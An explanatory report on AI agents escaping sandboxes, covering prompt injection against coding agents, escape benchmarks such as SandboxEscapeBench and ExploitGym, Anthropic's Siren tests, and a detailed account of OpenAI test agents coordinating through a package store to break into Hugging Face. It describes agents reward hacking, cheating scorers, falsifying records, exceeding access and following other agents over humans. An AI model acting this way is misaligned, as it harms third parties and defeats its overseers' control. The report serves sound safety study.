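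The four coding agents in The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* did escape by the definition used here, because they changed what happened on the host in a way the sandbox was meant to prevent. The article uses the subheading "The escape that isn't one" because the agents stayed inside. Google accepted the two findings about Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating. It considered them difficult to exploit, because the user would first have to be deceived or trust a project that contained hidden instructions. This does make an attack harder, but programmers often open strangers' projects.

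At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, contestants successfully attacked Codex using a single flaw, earning $40,000, and Cursor in two entries. Several other attempts on Codex and Claude Code used vulnerabilities that the vendors already knew about.

### Hidden instructions

An agent can write a harmful file while trying to complete its user's task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project from the internet, and the project's installation guide includes an instruction for AI agents to create a certain settings file. The agent may take this for an ordinary step and create the file. If the developer's editor then runs a command from that file, whoever wrote the guide has run a command on the developer's computer.

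A language model is vulnerable to this because it receives the user's request, the contents of web pages and the results of commands as one sequence of text, and nothing built into the model reliably marks which parts carry authority. Advocates of language-theoretic security recommend checking input before processing it, which works for a file format with a strict grammar. But such a check can't determine whether "update the settings before you continue" is honest advice or an attack, because that depends on who wrote it and what the user wants.

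Hidden instructions also make an attacker's work easier. An attacker using Cloudburst or VENOM first had to control the virtual machine and supply an exploit that suited the host. Attacking an agent can be done by publishing some text and waiting for the agent to read it. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent can then adapt, combine features and try again when something fails, so the attacker may not need to know much about the machine. Sometimes no escape is necessary. An agent with access to private files and an email account can send the files to someone, which is the leak through a legitimate channel that worried Lampson in 1973.

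Defences reduce the danger but don't remove it. A system called Agent-Sentry learns what an agent's normal runs look like and flags departures from them. On two benchmarks it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of legitimate runs continue, but an attacker who can try many times may still get through. Another system, the Open Agent Passport, checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero, provided they could not tamper with the checking software. Rashidi cites a finding that no defence against injection stops every attack when attackers adapt to it.

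### What researchers have studied so far

Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of the software around AI agents and sorts them into 17 categories. Six papers are on access control, six on testing escapes and other attacks, and five on isolation. Only two examine whether the rules people actually use are effective. Eight categories, including network filtering, have only one paper each.

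Nobody in the survey has compared isolation with access control on the same attacks. Developers mostly test their systems against attacks they designed themselves, so an operator can't tell which approach stops more attacks or how much using both would help. They also haven't tested their systems against the bypasses that ShellSieve found in real lists, although Rashidi thinks this would take little effort.

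Other gaps come from researchers working separately on similar problems. A web page can change after an agent has read it, and a tool can change after a user has approved it. Checking again just before acting might help in both cases, but the researchers studying these two problems don't cite each other. The papers on enforcement also assume that the rules are the right ones. The seL4 proofs have the same limit, but the people who write rules for coding agents are often in a hurry and have far less practice.

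Rashidi may have missed some relevant work, because he used search terms and followed citations rather than searching exhaustively. He checked that each paper exists and makes the claims he attributes to it, but did not repeat the experiments.

The last gap he identifies concerns agents that take actions nobody requested. In one study, researchers gave four agent products harmless tasks in about 7,500 runs and counted unrequested actions. When they removed a sentence stating what Claude Code was authorised to do, its rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Access rules won't stop such an action if the agent already has permission to take it. None of the access-control papers in the survey deals with this problem.

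## Controlled tests of whether AI agents can break out

Researchers test an AI model's ability to break out of a sandbox separately from its inclination to try. To measure ability, they put a model in a sandbox with a known weakness, tell it to break out and count its successes. To measure inclination, they give it ordinary work in a weak sandbox and see whether it breaks out without being asked.

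### How a capture-the-flag test works

Most tests of ability are capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluators prepare a target with at least one weakness and put the flag, a short piece of text, where the model should be able to read it only by exploiting that weakness. The model gets a task description and a way to run commands. An attempt ends when the model submits the right flag, gives up, or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A program compares the submitted text with the flag, so a false claim of success scores nothing.

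Evaluators often let a model try each task several times. They can then report its average success rate or the share of tasks it solved at least once. A model that succeeds once in five tries at every task scores 20% on the first measure and 100% on the second. The second measure matters more to a defender whose attacker can keep trying.

Cybench is a widely used suite of 40 professional-level tasks. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the top score on it rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months, which leaves little room to distinguish the best models. Its tasks are also puzzles, with flaws deliberately planted in fairly small programs.

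Later suites use real software. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of a bug, and has to write an input that triggers the bug rather than find a flag. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that a successful input must crash the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. An input that triggered an unrelated bug would normally crash both.

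Taking over a program requires much more than crashing it. ExploitGym, a suite from May 2026, tests whether agents can turn a crash into control of the program. SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, tests whether they can get out of a container.

| Suite | Tasks | What the agent has to do | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 40 | Solve competition puzzles | The right flag |
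| CyberGym | 1,507 | Trigger a known bug in real software | A crash in the old version but not the patched one |
| SandboxEscapeBench | 18 | Get out of a container | The right flag |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Turn a known bug into a working attack | The right flag, and a judge's approval |

### SandboxEscapeBench

Rahul Marchand of the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench with colleagues at AISI. Each scenario runs a container inside a virtual machine. The model runs commands in the container, and a flag is stored in a file on the virtual machine, so reading the flag proves that the model got out of the container. The virtual machine has no known vulnerabilities.

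The prompt specifies that the model is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness to look for. In most scenarios the model has root privileges inside the container. It can also reach the internet, though it has no search tool. Nobody is watching for an attack, so the model doesn't have to avoid detection.

The 18 scenarios cover three layers of a container system:

| Layer | Scenarios | Kinds of weakness |
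| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration, the software that manages many containers | 4 | Accounts with too many permissions, services that containers should not reach, flaws in management tools |
| Runtime, the software that starts and configures a container | 8 | Excessive privileges, exposed control services, writable host folders, known runc flaws |
| Kernel | 6 | Missing separation between processes, known kernel flaws |

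A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently. Their ratings never differed by more than two points on any scenario. A professional would need less than ten minutes for a level 1 scenario and an hour or two for a level 5 scenario.

The researchers first tested nine models, giving each of them five attempts at every scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Their results depended heavily on difficulty:

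| Difficulty | Scenarios | What an escape requires | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | Spotting a plain misconfiguration or using a well-known technique | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | Knowing a specific flaw or combining several steps | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | Researching a complex flaw, or detailed knowledge of the kernel | None |

The entry for the easiest levels can be inferred from the other entries, because neither model could have reached about 50% overall without solving almost all of those scenarios. These scenarios are also the ones an operator is most likely to create by accident, for example by giving a container extra privileges to get a prototype working.

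Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, in 16%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%, far below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Its low score may also partly reflect unwillingness rather than inability. The transcripts show that GPT-5.2 stopped working before it had used up its tokens in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained some form of refusal, often a request for authorisation.

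DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt and often claimed to have escaped when it had not. Because a submitted flag had to match exactly, these false claims did not count as escapes.

### Cheap attempts and larger budgets

Many escape attempts cost about $1 each. If a model has a 40% chance of exploiting a particular weakness on each attempt, five independent attempts would cost about $5 and give it a 92% chance of escaping at least once.

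The success rate also rose roughly log-linearly with the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. This pattern is an average over many scenarios and doesn't hold for each one. In some scenarios, nearly all successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, so a model stopped before that point would almost always fail. In others, successful attempts varied widely in length, and several short attempts could work better than one long one.

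Soon after publishing these results, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario, including those at levels 4 and 5, at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had broken its own sandbox.

| Model | Failures in 90 attempts | Failures in which the model broke its sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
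| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

These models had 40 times as many tokens as the first nine, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The larger budget can't explain the whole improvement, though, because Opus 4.6 had the same budget as Mythos Preview and failed more than twice as often.

A model breaks its sandbox when a failed exploit crashes the container, or sometimes the whole virtual machine, and the model can't run any more commands. The researchers count this as a failure because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's activity. That is reasonable for a monitored server, but less so for a machine whose owner simply restarts it, as happened repeatedly in Trail of Bits' experiment.

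### Had the models seen the answers?

Every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench uses a documented weakness with a known exploit. Maintainers fixed the two runc flaws, for example, in 2019 and 2024. A model's training data may include these exploits, so the model could be repeating a published attack instead of working one out.

Marchand and colleagues chose known weaknesses because the supply of zero-days keeps changing, while a fixed set of flaws lets evaluators compare one model with the next. They also keep a second set of scenarios private.

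In one experiment, they told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness each scenario contained, which helps to separate finding a weakness from using it. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with the hint, so recognising the right weakness had been taking up much of their effort. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. A model still has to recognise where an exploit applies and adapt it, so neither result fits mere recitation.

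For an operator who hasn't installed updates, it hardly matters whether an attacker remembers an exploit or invents one. Microsoft's container service, for example, was still running a 2016 version of runc in 2021. The difference matters a great deal to an operator who has updated everything, but SandboxEscapeBench doesn't show whether a fully updated container will hold. The Trail of Bits agent is better evidence on that question because it used three previously unknown flaws to leave a virtual machine.

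The models also found four ways to the flag that the designers hadn't intended. In one case, a model guessed a default password for the virtual machine. In another, a model used a default key that the software's makers had published, and it remembered both the key and where to find it. In the other two cases, a model used a different kernel flaw from the one the scenario was meant to test. Opus 4.5 did this even though a ready-made program for the intended exploit was in a folder it could read.

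The designers found these shortcuts by reading transcripts of successful attempts, and closed them. They had more reason to check for such mistakes than most sandbox operators do, because they knew that a model would be looking for a way out. They built the scenarios with great care but still left a default password in place.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a harder problem. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a real vulnerability, with a description and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn this into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 Chrome's V8 engine and 193 the Linux kernel.

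The kernel tasks come closest to a sandbox escape. The agent's process runs under tight restrictions inside a virtual machine, and it can read the flag only by gaining the kernel's privileges. Gaining those privileges would usually let an agent escape from a container.

An attempt counts as a success only if it obtains a flag and passes review by a second AI agent, the judge. The judge reads the record of the attempt to decide whether the exploit used the vulnerability in the task, and rejects attempts that used an easier flaw or reproduced a public exploit.

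Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the usual defences of the target software switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI also removed the filters that normally block such requests. The three leading models were:

| Model | Flags | Successes | Kernel successes | Exploits that still worked with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 12 | 45 |
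| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 1 | 3 |

The four other models succeeded in at most 15 tasks each. For the last column, the researchers repeated the tasks that a model had solved, with protections such as randomised memory addresses and the V8 sandbox switched on. These stopped most of the exploits, but 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits against V8 still worked, which suggests that Google's engineers were right to put another boundary around the whole process.

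Longer attempts helped Mythos Preview, the strongest model, most. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, and its total had not levelled off at six hours. Results under the standard time limit therefore understate what Mythos Preview can do.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than it appears from the totals. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and its results came from a single judge, based on Claude. Human experts checked 58 cases and found that this judge had twice wrongly accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug, while a judge based on GPT-5.5 had made no mistakes. The errors are too few to change the overall results, but they would tend to raise Mythos Preview's score.

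### Flags that prove less, or more, than intended

In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags, and Mythos Preview 69 of its 226, by exploiting a vulnerability other than the one it was given. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the main score so that they can compare agents on the same problem, but they consider the cases an important sign of ability. For sandboxing, the cases are at least as relevant as the intended solutions, because an agent can use any flaw it finds to escape. The complete count of flags is therefore the better guide to the danger, though some of the software was old and the agents may already have had information about its other flaws.

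Failures are harder to interpret. All the agents together, including those given six hours, solved 239 tasks. The remaining 659 may include hard tasks, impossible ones and some that the models declined to attempt. The researchers can't rule out impossible tasks because they don't have a working exploit for every one, and writing them would be extremely difficult. SandboxEscapeBench avoids this uncertainty because its designers wrote and tested a solution for each scenario.

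Wang and colleagues point out that the lack of solutions is an advantage, since a model can't have memorised an unpublished exploit. In one task, GPT-5.4 received a V8 bug first reported after the model's knowledge cutoff. The supplied input caused only a harmless error in the normal version of V8, but the agent found a way to corrupt memory and built a working exploit. The exploit failed when the researchers switched the defences back on.

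Impossible tasks can affect the score and may also lead an agent to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke out in July 2026.

### o1-preview and the target that did not start

In 2024, an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, did something similar on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was testing it on a capture-the-flag exercise, and the container it was supposed to attack failed to start. Marchand and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card, report that the model searched the network and found a Docker control service that the evaluators had left exposed by mistake. It used the service to start a container and read the flag.

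The model escaped through a misconfiguration that let it control containers on the evaluators' machine, which they had not intended. OpenAI considered this ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that the model had acquired more access when it could not reach its goal in the expected way. The score alone would also have been misleading, because the model retrieved the flag without attacking the program that the exercise was about. If the Docker service had been properly closed, the exercise would have been impossible and the same model would have failed it.

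o1-preview was told to hack something, but nobody told it to leave its sandbox. It is therefore debatable whether it broke a rule or merely solved the problem it was given.

### Claude Mythos Preview

An early version of Mythos Preview broke out while following a simulated user's instructions, so the escape is evidence of what the model can do. The escape became public in April 2026, and Futurism reports that the researcher in charge learned of it from an unexpected email. The model also posted about its method without being asked, and only those posts are evidence of what it does on its own initiative. That evidence is limited, because the posts come from a single episode and followed an instruction that had already encouraged the model to ignore a boundary.

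The model also tried to get around network restrictions during training, without being told to. Anthropic's AI-assisted review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that it tried in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes. It used the same technique as in the escape it had been told to make. In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used the internet only to complete its task, for example by downloading data that provided a shortcut.

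Anthropic also found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses during internal use. They were most common when the model lacked access it needed or a fault stopped it from working. For example, a model in an overly restrictive sandbox sometimes tried to start a job with looser permissions. These circumstances resemble the broken exercise that o1-preview faced. In an account of its defences, Anthropic says Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish their work, and warns that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

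Such low rates are hard to measure before release. Anthropic held back the first usable version for 24 hours of safety tests, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later use. If something happens once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Siren: tempting agents to leave

Evaluators can see more escapes by creating circumstances that encourage them. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed a useful file, login credential or simulated internet service just outside. The prompts neither told the models to leave the sandbox nor gave them permission to.

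*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, which were the same for every model. Some prompts added pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Each weak sandbox ran inside a hardened one, much as AISI's containers run inside virtual machines.

The researchers distinguish between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and "misaligned use", which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were between 0.6% and 1.6%. The rate was 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

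By the definition used here, the newer models still escaped or tried to escape quite often, though in scenarios the researchers had designed to tempt them. Their behaviour afterwards improved much more. A separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios found a similar change. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't know exactly why the newer models did better. The company's researchers think training the models to respect boundaries may have helped. Without a clear cause, it is hard to predict whether the improvement will carry over to situations unlike those in the test.

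The researchers also changed the scenarios to find out what had led the models outside:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
| --- | --- |
| Removing deadlines and warnings about failure | 6 percentage points at most |
| Removing wording that granted wide powers over the machine, or that asked for an exhaustive search and a list of the places searched | A fall of 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
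| Describing the sandbox and listing six rules | A fall of 68% to 96% from each model's original rate |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses | A fall of 7 to 33 points |

Pressure had surprisingly little effect. The wording about authority and searching mattered far more, and a model could reasonably take some of it as permission. A person told "you have full control of this machine, look everywhere" might also use a way out that the speaker had forgotten about. Many of the escapes in Siren may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than a willingness to break rules. This explanation is less plausible for misaligned use, which the researchers counted only when the task could not justify it.

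One of the six rules was that the model should stop and say so if it needed something it hadn't been given. The reporting tool also gave the model an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's products that checks an agent's actions before they run. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

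Siren did not compare rules with stronger sandboxes, so it can't show that clear rules "do more than any wall", as Faisal concludes. The models it tested mostly followed the rules once told what they were. Written rules would be a weak defence against a model that an attacker had hijacked. 杨 reports that Anthropic itself says these measures can't replace a properly configured and updated sandbox.

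The company also warns against reading Siren's rates as the chance of an escape in ordinary use. The scenarios combined a weak sandbox with a useful object outside it, which would make escapes more common than usual. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all six faced the same scenarios, but they cover only Anthropic's models.

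### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may take more risks because it assumes nothing is real. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal workings that the model was considering whether it was being tested, often without mentioning this in its answers. Anthropic considers the rate low enough for the tests to remain informative alongside its other evidence, but accepts that making tests realistic is a continuing problem.

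A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of whether it will try to escape more than tests of whether it can. SandboxEscapeBench tells the model that it is playing an escape game, so the model doesn't have to guess. Siren depends on the model treating the work as real, and a weak sandbox with exactly the right credential outside it could look suspicious.

An agent may also be able to learn from its sandbox who is testing it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform. They had tried to remove identifying information, but the agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of a person operating the system and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. Leaving the purpose of a test out of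 the prompt is therefore not enough to hide it from an agent.

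## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, the suite in which an agent must turn a known bug into a working exploit, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The fullest evidence comes from two reports dated August 26. OpenAI wrote one, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the other with Redwood Research.

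### How the investigators worked

OpenAI based its technical report on its own records. Its staff searched the actions and reasoning of agents in millions of training and test runs, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. OpenAI had far more data than anyone else, but it was investigating its own conduct.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and studied the agents' messages and transcripts, which record each action and the reasoning the model wrote before taking it.

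The extra visits gave the investigators a much fuller record. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When the investigators tried to trace a sample of messages to their senders, most of the senders' transcripts were missing, and OpenAI's own check found that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which METR believes cover a little over 90% of the board's activity.

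OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it did remove some, including details of how it had trained the main model. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

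METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, but OpenAI had read theirs and drew on it, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

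### A package store becomes a message board

The agents got their software from an internal package store, JFrog's Artifactory. If the store did not have a package that an agent requested, it downloaded a copy from the public internet.

On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a way to do it. It tried and failed to make the store fetch the files, and left a file of its own in the store. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it didn't have. It reasoned that other agents might have a copy and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added more, using the login OpenAI had given all the agents for installing packages.

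By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on notes that other agents had left in the store. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the store.

The agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI's responders found unauthorised accounts and programs in it, took it offline and reported the flaw to JFrog. They put a rebuilt store into service on July 6. The rebuild erased the agents' notes. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day.

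### From the rebuilt store to Hugging Face

Just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas as the name of a folder in the store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within four hours, the agents had also found a way to cheat on every task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one without attacking the target program. But they didn't think this would be enough, because the published version of ExploitGym has a judge that reads the record of each attempt.

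On July 9, two agents broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machines around them. One tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network filter blocked it, so the agent got out through the package store instead. Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network.

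On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it uploaded a specially made dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its secrets. About 12 hours later, another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours after that, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

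By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for the company's databases, messaging and internal network. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never went into use.

About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

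Many agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12, including those that had done the most to coordinate the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. It reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI, which didn't know that the agents were its own, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

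Meanwhile, agents in OpenAI's tests were also attacking OpenAI. On July 19 they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity linked to the package store, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials.

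On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the intrusion.

### One store with three functions

OpenAI's central mistake was to treat the package store as a place for downloads. It had three properties that are useful in a package store but together undid the isolation of the agents:

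| Property | Why a package store has it | What the agents did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many agents shared it | One service can supply every test | Noticed traces of one another |
| Agents could write to it | It keeps copies of packages for later use | Left messages and files |
| It could fetch from outside | It has to download packages | Sent requests to the internet |

OpenAI had blocked direct connections and assumed this kept the agents offline, but they could reach the store, which had access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) still described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it announced the incident on July 21. Under Lampson's 1973 rule, a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or trustworthy. OpenAI trusted the store to send only its intended requests, but flaws in the software made that trust misplaced.

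The message board is harder to blame on JFrog. As METR understands it, JFrog does not specifically design Artifactory to keep users' activity separate. An agent could create the folders that carried its messages with only the permissions for installing packages.

OpenAI's repair in early July removed the shared login, blocked the flaw that had made agents administrators and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuilt store was still shared, and it still let agents write to it and fetched from the internet. Within two days, the agents had regained their way out and their message board. If OpenAI had filled the store in advance and given it no internet connection of its own, it could not have passed requests to the internet, whatever flaws its software had.

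The flaws were serious too. JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026).

### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Before the incident, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

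OpenAI's models had failed to solve 22% of the targets, though those weren't necessarily all impossible. METR cites a higher estimate, by ExploitGym's designers, that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Both figures can be right because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model could have "solved" an impossible task by exploiting a different flaw.

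An impossible task can also keep an agent running until its budget runs out, because the agent never finds an answer that would let it stop. OpenAI had given some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. It found that agents set to use more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board, so the effect of impossible tasks is hard to separate from the effect of time.

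In the typical path METR describes, an agent gets stuck, starts looking for ways to cheat, and examines the package store, one of the few services it can reach, where it finds the other agents' messages. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority followed this path, but those that did usually joined the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

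The board let agents do things that METR thinks none could have done alone. Agents divided up the work, passed on their notes when their time ran out, and set up rules for vetoing or pausing one another's actions. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of completing a task to run experiments for the group. But the cooperation often broke down, with agents overwriting one another's work, ignoring requests to pause and confusing one agent with another.

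Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this message as authorisation.

Some agents refused to take part. In one case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first complied. But the second agent didn't veto the hacking itself. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

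### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to repeat whatever earned a high score. A model can earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Q\*bert* network that repeatedly lured an enemy off the pyramid is a harmless example.

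OpenAI found more worrying examples in the training of the models involved in the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, got hold of the original and copied it. In another task, an agent had to produce a social media post with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent gained root access to the machine and changed it. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

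OpenAI then searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents. Some of that training happened while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so the model may have learned from these gaps in its sandbox.

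This explanation of the attack is plausible, but OpenAI's evidence mainly shows that the behaviour grew during training. It includes no comparison with a similar model that never received these rewards. METR could not check the explanation because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question.

### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

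The responders had identified both of the unintended uses of the store that later made the attack possible. This was more than noticing a network scan, which is easy to mistake for part of a hacking test. Eight days after the June alert, OpenAI was investigating a full takeover of the same service.

OpenAI explained in its August 26 post that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The company therefore already had the crucial information when it decided to restart the tests, but that information had not reached the people who needed it.

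OpenAI also missed the attack while it was happening. It used AI monitors to read the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company learned of the breach only about a week later. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI broadly accepts this. Its post says the early signals "should have" led to a faster response, though its technical report says "could have".

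### Answers, or knowledge of the scorer?

When OpenAI announced the incident in July, it said the agents were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Its technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But METR concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so they could get it to accept flags they had obtained by cheating. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

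METR had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
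| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

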